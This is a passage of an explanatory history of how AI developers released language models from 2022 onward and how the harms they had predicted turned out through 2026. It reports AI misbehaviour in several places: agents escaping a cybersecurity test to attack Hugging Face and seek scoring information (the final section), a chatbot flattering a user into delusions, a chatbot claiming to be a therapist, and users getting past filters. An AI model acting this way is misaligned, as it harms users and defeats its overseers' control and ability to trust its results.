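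The second group covers unintentional harm. Developers should test their models thoroughly, reduce sources of bias in the training data, and use techniques such as human feedback to make unsafe behaviour less common. They should also document known weaknesses, including bias and insecure code, because precautions can't remove every fault.

The third group concerns how developers work with other people. Under it, developers should employ teams with diverse backgrounds, ask for outside opinions, and publish what they learn about safety and misuse. They should also treat everyone who works on a model with respect, for example by letting data labelers refuse a particular task.

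Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CSET and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models supplied supportive comments, but none of the comments included a promise to follow the recommendations. Google called them "a thoughtful step taken by these AI providers", and seemed to treat them as mainly for other companies. Percy Liang, the director of the Stanford centre, praised the effort but wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society to take part. He also said that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

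Meta, DeepMind, EleutherAI and BigScience were not among the supporters, though this does not show that they objected. The three companies had based the recommendations on selling access through an API. They hoped the recommendations would also be useful to developers who published their models, although such developers cannot monitor or limit use. Meta had recently taken a different approach to controlling misuse by offering its largest model to researchers under a licence that banned military and surveillance uses.

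The companies could enforce their own terms against customers, but the recommendations were voluntary, with no inspections, deadlines or penalties. The companies expected the text to "change significantly over time". An outsider could check whether a company had published its rules or described its models' weaknesses, but would find it much harder to show that a company had tested a model too little, because the recommendations set no minimum standard and no threshold for when a model was too dangerous to release. They also left out schoolwork, jobs and over-reliance, which OpenAI's researchers had already written about, and emotional dependence, which Google's researchers had written about.

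## The release decisions of 2022, up to ChatGPT

By 2022 Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all knew that their models invented facts and could produce offensive text, and each built a chatbot or similar tool that the public could have used. Meta put two online and withdrew one within days. Anthropic did not release its chatbot. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, while it was still testing a better model. Google knew of similar problems and allowed only a limited trial of LaMDA.

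### Meta's three releases

On 3 May 2022, Meta announced OPT-175B, which it had built to match GPT-3 in size and, roughly, in ability. Researchers had been able to send GPT-3 questions for two years but could not examine its weights, and Meta wanted to give them a comparable model that they could examine. It published smaller versions for anyone to download and sent the largest to researchers who applied. It also published its engineers' logbook, which recorded the crashes and restarts that companies usually leave out of their papers.

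Susan Zhang, Stephen Roller and colleagues at Meta reported in the technical paper that OPT-175B wrote toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and made more stereotyped associations than GPT-3 in most of the categories they tested. They suspected that the Reddit conversations in its training data were the cause. They considered the technology "premature for commercial deployment".

The form of release fits that judgement fairly well, since Meta gave the largest model to people who wanted to study its faults rather than selling it. The licence was the weak point, because Meta could refuse an applicant but could not stop an approved researcher from passing on the file. A later Meta model, LLaMA, leaked in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sending it to researchers.

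On 5 August, three months after releasing OPT-175B, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot based on that model, online for adults in the United States. It could search the internet and remember earlier parts of a conversation. Before using it, people had to accept that it might make untrue or offensive statements and agree not to provoke them on purpose. Within days, reporters got it to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and claim that Donald Trump was still president.

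Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's AI research, replied that the offensive answers were painful to see but that public demonstrations were important for building better chatbots. Meta had by then collected about 260,000 messages from BlenderBot 3, and users had flagged 0.11% of its responses as inappropriate. At that rate, roughly 290 of the messages would have been inappropriate, though the true number could have been higher or lower because only a quarter of the participants gave feedback. The press quoted a handful of the inappropriate messages. Meta kept the demonstration running despite the embarrassment, a risk Google's executives had been unwilling to take with Meena or LaMDA.

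Meta put its language model Galactica online on 15 November. The company had trained it on about 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other reference works, and offered it as a tool for summarising research, writing encyclopedia articles and suggesting citations. Scientists soon found that it invented papers and attributed them to real researchers. One user got it to write an article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and found that it "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative".

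Meta took the demonstration down after three days of what Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* called "scorching criticism" from scholars. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it. Anyone could still download the model itself.

The Galactica website had warned that the output might be unreliable, but Meta had also told people to use the model for science, where false citations are especially damaging and users were well able to spot them. BlenderBot 3 also invented things but stayed online, probably because people expected less of a chatbot than of a reference work. A model's reception therefore depended heavily on what its developer said it was for.

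### Anthropic keeps its chatbot back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. By that summer it could have released Claude to the public, but it decided to use it for safety research instead. In a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, the company explained that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new abilities even when it published nothing about how they worked. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and what the public already had was smaller.

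The fullest argument that this restraint meant something is in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, published in October 2023. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner asked how a company or government could convince others that it would behave cautiously. They took four kinds of costly signal from the study of international relations:

- *Tying hands* means making a public promise that would be costly to break.
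- A *sunk cost* is a price paid at the start that the sender cannot recover.
- An *installment cost* is one the sender has to keep paying.
- A *reducible cost* is paid at the start, but the sender can recover some of it later.

The 2023 paper "Decoding Intentions" describes Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an "installment cost", because Anthropic gave up customers and publicity for as long as it waited and could not get that time back. The paper contrasts this with ChatGPT, whose success, in the paper's view, led other companies into "frantic corner-cutting". OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks in 2023, but in the paper's view ChatGPT's release had overshadowed any reassurance this gave.

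Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the paper. According to Fortune (2024), Sam Altman had "laid into" her over it because it implicitly criticised the company. Her praise of Anthropic is more credible because she had no obvious reason to flatter an OpenAI competitor. But by late 2023 she had doubts about Altman, which may have influenced the comparison.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in the summer of 2022 meets most of the criteria for a sacrifice. The company lost time in a market where being first turned out to matter, and the decision was consistent with its warning that February that commercial pressure would lead developers to release models they did not fully understand. But Anthropic did not announce at the time that it was holding a chatbot back, so the decision could not reassure competitors. Journalists later reported that rumours about the chatbot instead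 caused concern at OpenAI.

The commercial cost to Anthropic of not releasing Claude first is hard to calculate. Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Fortune, 2023) reported that more than a million people had used ChatGPT within five days of its release. OpenAI's own documents forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024, up from just under $30 million in 2022. Anthropic might have won much of that business by releasing first. But Claude might also have been received as badly as BlenderBot 3, and Anthropic had fewer computers than OpenAI to handle a sudden surge of users.

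Anthropic said it was withholding Claude because it worried about a race to build more powerful AI. It had studied offensive and dishonest answers closely that year, but it did not cite protecting schools or people who might depend on a chatbot as a reason. In that respect, its decision resembles OpenAI's delay of the GPT-3 paper in 2020, when some of Anthropic's people still worked there.

### Why OpenAI released an older model first

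ChatGPT used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. GPT-4 finished training that August, so OpenAI spent the autumn preparing to release a model it knew was weaker than one it already had.

The project began in early 2022. According to Kahn, OpenAI's researchers thought a chatbot would suit reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a conversation would give the model constant feedback on its mistakes. They used much the same method as for InstructGPT, but with dialogues. Contractors wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies.

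The first outsiders to try the chatbot were not impressed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that testers were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the data to train them. Releasing the general chatbot was almost a last resort. Brockman recalled thinking, "I don't know if this is going to work."

People who worked on ChatGPT gave a similar account in an article for The Verge, reposted as techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). Some wanted to narrow ChatGPT to a tool for meetings, writing or coding, but John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for keeping it general. The team thought of chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedents, and Galactica had just failed in public. Some colleagues wanted to wait and launch with GPT-4, which was already in development with extra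 features such as web browsing.

The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's staff got an unexpected instruction in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot quickly, and that ChatGPT was ready 13 days later. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4 early in 2023, but some of its executives feared that a competitor would release a chatbot first. They also thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve GPT-4.

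Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard that a competitor, Anthropic, was working on a chatbot. Executives presented ChatGPT to staff as a "low-key research preview" that would show how people used such a system and let the public get used to it. Hao also covers the launch in her book *Empire of AI*.

Money is another possible motive. OpenAI was raising funds when it released ChatGPT, and it expected to lose about $544.5 million in 2022, excluding employees' stock options. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment, reportedly of up to $10 billion. OpenAI told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence. That is plausible, because its staff expected little of the launch, so its executives were unlikely to have relied on it to impress investors.

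The reports about competition come mainly from unnamed employees, while the executives who spoke on the record emphasized learning and feedback. The two explanations are compatible. Learning from users was a reason to release a chatbot eventually, but fear of Anthropic better explains why OpenAI did it in two weeks. Anthropic had kept quiet about its chatbot partly to avoid starting a race, but OpenAI found out anyway and assumed Anthropic would release it.

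Safety was also a reason not to start with GPT-4. OpenAI began asking outside experts to attack the model in the late summer of 2022. Murgia (2023) reported in the Financial Times that they tested it for falsehoods, verbal manipulation, dangerous scientific knowledge and the potential to help with plagiarism and crime. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after training it. Launching it in November 2022 would have cut that period by more than half.

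### What OpenAI tested, and what it warned of

ChatGPT's developers told MIT Technology Review, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*, that OpenAI's staff and some outside groups had tried to make it misbehave, and that trusted users had given feedback before the launch. Schulman said the main concern was that it made things up. But because InstructGPT and similar models were already available, the team reasoned that ChatGPT was fit to release if it was more truthful and safer than those models. It met that standard in what Schulman called "limited evaluations".

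OpenAI had used the same argument for the last GPT-2 release, when it compared the full model with the version before it. The comparison is sensible if the same people use the new system in the same way as the old one. It fails if the new system is much easier to use. If a new chatbot gives false answers half as often as the old one but people ask it ten times as many questions, they will receive five times as many false answers. OpenAI had measured how often its models gave false answers, but it was guessing at how much more people would use the new one.

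OpenAI underestimated how many people would use ChatGPT. Hao and Warzel reported that some employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and that the highest bet was 100,000. Neuron Makers, an unsigned web page, puts the internal guess in the low tens of thousands but does not attribute it to anyone. Both figures could be right if the bets varied, but the one from named reporters is safer to use. The actual number was at least ten times the highest bet. Kahn reported that Altman said in January 2023 that he "would have expected maybe one order of magnitude less of everything", and that Mira Murati, by then the chief technology officer, was also surprised.

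OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's success is credible, although the company had an incentive to sound surprised, since an unexpected success is easier to forgive than a reckless launch. Being unprepared for the demand hurt the company, whose servers repeatedly ran out of capacity in the first weeks. OpenAI had also drawn little attention to the launch. Liam Fedus, who helped to build ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review that the team had not wanted to "oversell it" as a major breakthrough.

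In the blog post announcing ChatGPT, OpenAI warned that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. A model trained to be more cautious would refuse questions that it could answer correctly. And contractors wrote example answers from their own knowledge, so the model learned to answer confidently even when it lacked that knowledge.

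The post also warned that ChatGPT was wordy, that a small change in a question could change the answer, and that it guessed what an unclear question meant instead of asking. It said ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. OpenAI had added a filter for unsafe content but expected it to miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. Users could report bad answers, and OpenAI offered prizes for the most useful feedback.

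These are faults in individual answers, which OpenAI's training and testing measured. The post did not discuss what effects good answers might have. It gave no advice to teachers, though in 2020 OpenAI's researchers had listed fraudulent essays among GPT-3's possible misuses. It also did not mention jobs, emotional dependence or propaganda. OpenAI researchers were then finishing a report with Georgetown and Stanford that identified a free, simple text generator as a tool that could increase propaganda.

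According to Hao and Warzel, a few OpenAI employees objected before the launch because they thought GPT-4 had stretched the company too thin to take on a chatbot that could change the risks. OpenAI had introduced a tool for monitoring users' behaviour only months earlier and was still working on it. Other employees thought the extra danger was small because GPT-3.5 had already been tested and sold. Many who were not directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not notice that ChatGPT had come out.

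### What the directors were told

The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent was supposed to enforce the Charter's duty to humanity. In May 2026 two former directors testified about what the board had known. They were witnesses in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the non-profit's mission.

On 6 May, the court in Oakland played a recorded deposition by Toner. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that she described the board as routinely uninformed about important developments. Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge's live blog of the trial that Toner had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things"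 and had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help it oversee the company.

Shivon Zilis, who was also a director in 2022, testified the same day. She said all the directors had expressed "extreme concern" that OpenAI had launched something so big without communicating with them. According to Robertson and colleagues, she said this was the first concern about Altman she had raised inside OpenAI.

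Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) gives a shorter version of her testimony that can mislead. It places the board's concern in the period when OpenAI was preparing the release, which makes it sound as if the directors had objected and been overruled. If they had not been told in advance, they could only have complained afterwards. She objected to the lack of communication, and she does not say in either account that ChatGPT was too dangerous to release.

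"The board" is also too broad a term here. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, were directors in November 2022 and worked at OpenAI. The directors left out were those from outside the company, whose job was to check the ones who worked there.

Toner had made the same claim on a podcast in May 2024, before Musk filed this lawsuit. Altman said then that he disagreed significantly with her recollection. Bret Taylor, who had become OpenAI's chairman, replied that an outside review had found that the old board did not remove Altman in 2023 over product safety or the pace of development. That may be right, but it does not address Toner's claim. Lopatto and Field reported that Altman, testifying in 2026, said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. Under cross-examination he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

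A better defence is that OpenAI's staff thought in November 2022 that they were publishing a modest demonstration of a model customers had been using for months. Few companies would ask their directors to approve that. The defence is reasonable as far as ChatGPT's abilities go, but executives had treated the launch as urgent enough to interrupt preparations for GPT-4, and they could have told the outside directors about it in one email.

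The witnesses were not neutral. Zilis worked for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and had four children with him. Musk's lawyers represented her. The defence presented her as his ally inside OpenAI, and California Insider (2026) reported that lawyers searched her messages for contradictions with her earlier deposition. Asked whether her job as a director had included passing information to Musk, she said, "Certainly not." Altman testified that he had kept her on the board partly to stay on friendly terms with Musk.

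Toner had voted to remove Altman and had her own decision to justify. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, but she also said she had wanted him to remain in charge. She had founded a competing company, and Musk owned one too. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had told a reassuring story about how such companies govern themselves.

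The evidence on the narrow point about ChatGPT is still fairly strong. Toner and Zilis had different loyalties but gave matching accounts under oath, and Toner had given hers two years earlier. The verdict does not affect this evidence. *Musk v. Altman live updates*, from ABC7 News, quotes the judge telling the lawyers early on that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, Fortune (2026) reported, and the judge accepted its finding. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal.

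### GPT-4 in India, and the safety of OpenAI's secrets

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review their most capable models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation, says that the users did not know about the test and that OpenAI had advised against it.

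In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees complained publicly about the company's attitude to risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that their only specific allegation came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who said that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft first denied this but then told The New York Times that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model before the safety board reviewed them.

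*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from *The Optimist*, a 2025 book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to the summary, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the test in India.

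This is a more serious failure than the silence over ChatGPT. No rule required OpenAI to consult anyone about a research preview, but here the two companies had agreed on a review and Microsoft went ahead without it. The published accounts do not show that the test hurt anybody, but they do show that the review could achieve little when one partner ignored it and the directors learned of the test late or not at all.

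OpenAI employees had also raised concerns about security before ChatGPT, according to five people quoted in a November 2026 Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The employees thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. Most of OpenAI's code was in one large collection, and anybody with access to it could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. Employees took these concerns to senior managers and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

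OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. It said that it keeps its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that the shared collection does not contain its models' weights. The report covers several years and does not always date the complaints. The complaint about keeping pace with Anthropic, for example, fits the period after ChatGPT better, because Anthropic had no competing product before 2023.

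These warnings were about theft and bear on social harm only indirectly. Anyone who stole a model, or enough information to build one, would escape the monitoring and bans that were OpenAI's main safeguard. Employees who doubted the company's security therefore had reason to doubt that safeguard too.

### The argument over iterative deployment

In the launch post, OpenAI described ChatGPT as the latest step in its policy of iterative deployment. The case for the policy is that a company can't foresee every use of a model, and would never release one if it tried to do so first. Earlier planning and testing had missed both uses and faults. OpenAI had planned for propaganda, but people used its models for spam and for the game AI Dungeon, and one man used them to talk to a simulation of his fiancée. The 324 people Anthropic paid to attack its models never asked for malicious code. Meta's researchers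 had not stopped Galactica from inventing citations, and scientists found the problem within hours of its release.

Its supporters add that the first lessons should come from a weak system. A school or newspaper that encounters a mediocre chatbot in 2022 has some time to adjust before a better one arrives. If OpenAI had kept everything secret until GPT-4 or its successors, people would have faced a much larger change at once. A company can also correct a chatbot that runs on its own computers after releasing it, which it can't do with weights that others have downloaded, such as those of GPT-2 or OPT-175B.

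There is evidence that releasing a model helps developers find and fix some faults. *The Playground is Open* (Winters, 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil liberties group, a week after ChatGPT's launch, collected examples that users had posted. When asked for a program to decide whether a child's life should be saved, based on race and sex, ChatGPT had written one that saved everyone except black boys. Users had also found prompts that got past the filters. OpenAI could study these cases and train later versions to refuse such requests.

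The examples support the critics equally well. Bias of this kind was the best-documented fault in the literature, and OpenAI had been measuring it since GPT-2, so it did not need to release the system to a million people to learn that the problem existed. For known faults, iterative deployment meant releasing the system before fixing it, which in effect made test subjects of the people who encountered the faults in the meantime.

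ChatGPT's users had chosen to try it and could read the warnings, but it also affected many people who had never registered for an account, such as teachers who had to mark machine-written essays and readers of invented news stories. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of a school term without asking schools, and Kahn reports that students were using it for homework within 24 hours.

The usual comparison for ChatGPT's release is a medical trial, which also tests something on people because some questions can't be answered in the laboratory. But medical researchers start with a few volunteers who know the risks, decide in advance what they will measure, and let an independent committee stop the trial if patients are being hurt. OpenAI had not published how it would measure ChatGPT's success or what results would lead it to stop. The comparison is unfair in one way, because a bad answer from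 a chatbot is usually far less dangerous than a bad drug.

Learning from use also depends on seeing the harm. OpenAI could count blocked requests and read complaints about particular answers, but it had no similar way to detect that a pupil had stopped learning to write or that a user was slowly becoming dependent on the chatbot.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that learns something alarming can slow down only if it is willing to fall behind, and each release puts pressure on other companies. Early in 2023, Axios predicted that whatever restraint Google and Meta had shown could now erode, and reported that Google had declared a "code red". OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT at any time, but that would not undo its effect on competitors. Kokotajlo later accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be first.

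The case for gradual release is strong, but ChatGPT is a doubtful example of it. OpenAI had kept a waiting list for GPT-3 for about 17 months and approved each product before launch. With ChatGPT, it could have limited access to a small number of people, given schools a few weeks' notice, or waited until its monitoring tool was finished, and still learned from real use. Instead, it let anyone in a supported country sign up for free on the first day. Its staff seem to have considered this a small step because the model was only slightly better than the last one and they expected at most 100,000 users.

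## The predictions compared with events, 2022 to 2026

By December 2026 all the main harms that developers had written about before ChatGPT had occurred in some form, but the scale of each harm often did not match the attention developers had given it. There was little sign that propaganda, their leading fear, had changed public opinion. Cheating became common among students, although OpenAI's researchers had given it only a few words. Florida and eight other states sued OpenAI in 2026 over harms such as suicide and delusions, which OpenAI's early papers had mentioned briefly or not at all.

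### Cheating, bias, false answers and insecure code

The *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, published by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, found that 88% of the undergraduates surveyed had used AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. The most common uses were explaining ideas and summarising articles, which many universities allow, but 18% had put AI-written text directly into their work. The 18% figure is closer to a measure of cheating, though it may be too low because students were reporting on themselves.

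OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 warned that bias could do harm in a product that summarised job applications. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three openly available models match CVs to job descriptions, changing only the names on the CVs. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in 11%. Employers might not use these particular models, but the result shows that bias was still a problem after five years of research on it.

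OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-2's model card in 2019 that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction". For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC checked about 3,000 answers from four assistants. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites the study's finding that the assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time, but this figure includes answers with poor sourcing. Major errors of accuracy appeared in 20% of answers, which is the fairer figure to compare with early warnings about invented facts.

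One of those warnings closely resembled a later case. In 2021 DeepMind's researchers imagined a model telling someone with aneurysm symptoms that they were probably hungover. The Florida Attorney General cites a 2026 study in which two people used very similar words to tell a chatbot about symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which often comes from a burst aneurysm. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

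The participants in that study were acting out scenarios, so nobody was hurt. Its main result was also less simple than Florida suggests. The models identified the right conditions about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the full scenario. People who used the models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. Much of the trouble therefore arose in the conversations between people and models, which most of the developers' early tests had not covered.

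The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks in which a careless programmer could introduce a known security weakness. Its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report* found such a weakness in 45% of the results, and larger models did little better than smaller ones. OpenAI had also found that size made little difference when it tested Codex in 2021. Veracode sells tools for finding these flaws and chose tasks prone to them, so the share of ordinary code with such flaws is probably lower.

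### Disinformation

OpenAI began to publish reports on the abuse of its models in February 2024. By October 2025 it had stopped and reported more than 40 networks, though that total includes networks engaged in fraud and hacking. In its first report devoted to covert propaganda, in May 2024, it described five campaigns and rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. In October 2025 OpenAI concluded that attackers were adding AI to their old methods to work faster and were not gaining new abilities from it.

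Anthropic described a more inventive operation in April 2025. A firm that ran campaigns for paying clients had used Claude to manage more than 100 fake accounts and decide when each should comment on, like or share a real person's post. None of the accounts' posts went viral. The case fits the forecast by OpenAI, Georgetown and Stanford that language models would help such firms.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was then about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but posts matching the plan appeared online anyway. Few people seem to have engaged with the campaign.

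Threat reports have the same weakness as OpenAI's monitoring of forums in 2019, since skilled users are the hardest to catch. A company also has a reason to report that it caught a campaign early. Independent studies help correct for this.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After its operators started using AI to rewrite articles, they published more and covered more subjects, and readers in an experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. This is better evidence that AI lowers the cost of real propaganda than the earlier laboratory tests were. The researchers did not show that the site changed anybody's vote.

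Experiments with chatbots found larger effects on opinion than most people had expected from written propaganda. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The conversations changed opinions considerably more than a written message did. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

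Tailoring the argument to the person made little difference. The 2018 malicious use report had suggested that chatbots might win people's trust in long conversations and that campaigns might send personalised messages to swing voters. On this evidence, the first prediction was much more accurate. But the participants were paid to hold a conversation, while a propagandist has to find people who will discuss politics with an unfamiliar chatbot without being paid.

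Developers were right that language models would make propaganda cheaper and could make it persuasive. They seem to have overestimated how soon this propaganda would matter, probably because they thought more about writing it than about getting people to read it. The evidence is weakest on slow effects, such as a gradual loss of trust in everything online.

### Emotional dependence and self-harm

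In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI said then that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so each figure represents about 1.2 million people. Many would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and the estimates don't show how many it helped or harmed.

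The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to imitate a sympathetic friend because this kept people talking, provided more training data and sold subscriptions. The state cites the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents say ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI had denied responsibility in its reply to his parents' own lawsuit, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

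Several of Florida's other examples concern delusions. ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had not finished high school, that he had made a great mathematical discovery, and he believed it for weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, later examined the conversations. According to the Florida Attorney General, he found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous".

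The research cited in the complaint is weaker than Florida makes it sound. In a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to spend, so lonely people may have used it more. In another study, researchers found all six standard signs of behavioural addiction in teenagers' accounts of using chatbots. The accounts came from a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a different product, and teenagers worried about their own use are more likely to post there.

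Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states used the same outside lawyers and that the complaints share long identical passages. The lawsuits therefore do not represent eight separate investigations. The states accuse OpenAI of promising safety it did not deliver, building dependence through flattery and imitated emotion, and collecting children's data without proper consent.

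OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and all the incidents in the suits may have happened before then. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested the new version and said some of its protections did not work as intended.

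Earlier in 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her stalker's delusions. The company responded that it had trained ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and "guide people toward real-world support", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

### Character.AI

Character.AI's founders, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, probably knew about the risk of dependence before they launched the service, because they had co-written the LaMDA paper, which named that risk. They opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and by March 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion. Its main attraction was long conversations with invented characters, the use to which the warning was most relevant.

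In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the chatbot had presented itself as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and a lover. DeepMind's list had included a chatbot that falsely claims to be a therapist.

Character.AI said it was heartbroken and added protections, including a message directing users to a suicide helpline. Google said it had no part in designing or managing the product. In court, Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the case to continue, saying she was not prepared to accept that argument at that stage.

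More families sued, and in October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company and Google agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths in those cases. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

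### Jobs and programming

The effect of AI on programmers' speed has changed quickly. In early 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, allowing AI on a randomly chosen half. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

In February 2026, METR published results from a follow-up experiment. Programmers who had taken part in the first experiment finished an estimated 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. They were probably also too low, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Models have improved a great deal since then.

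*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to show that, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. By July 2025, the number of software developers of that age was nearly 20% below its peak, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the fall, though the researchers allowed for changes that affected a whole firm.

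Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory reached a milder conclusion in *Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026. They found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was only just statistically significant. Both studies suggest that companies have mostly responded to AI by hiring fewer beginners, which can easily go unnoticed in official unemployment figures.

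DeepMind's researchers had thought mass unemployment unlikely in the short to medium term, and these figures supported that judgement. OpenAI had expected coding tools to have a limited effect at first and perhaps to displace some programmers later, which was broadly right but too vague to test.

### Systems that acted on their own

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, described how an AI system might cause unintended harm. In one example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess disables its vision. The paper covered AI in general and appeared years before a language model could carry out a task on a computer.

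In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The models were running as *agents*, which can use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's account that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. In a joint letter in August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other states cited Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions.

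Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR's investigation, published in August, suggested they were mainly looking for information about how OpenAI would score it. Either way, like the robot, they were pursuing a good result in a way their developers had not intended.

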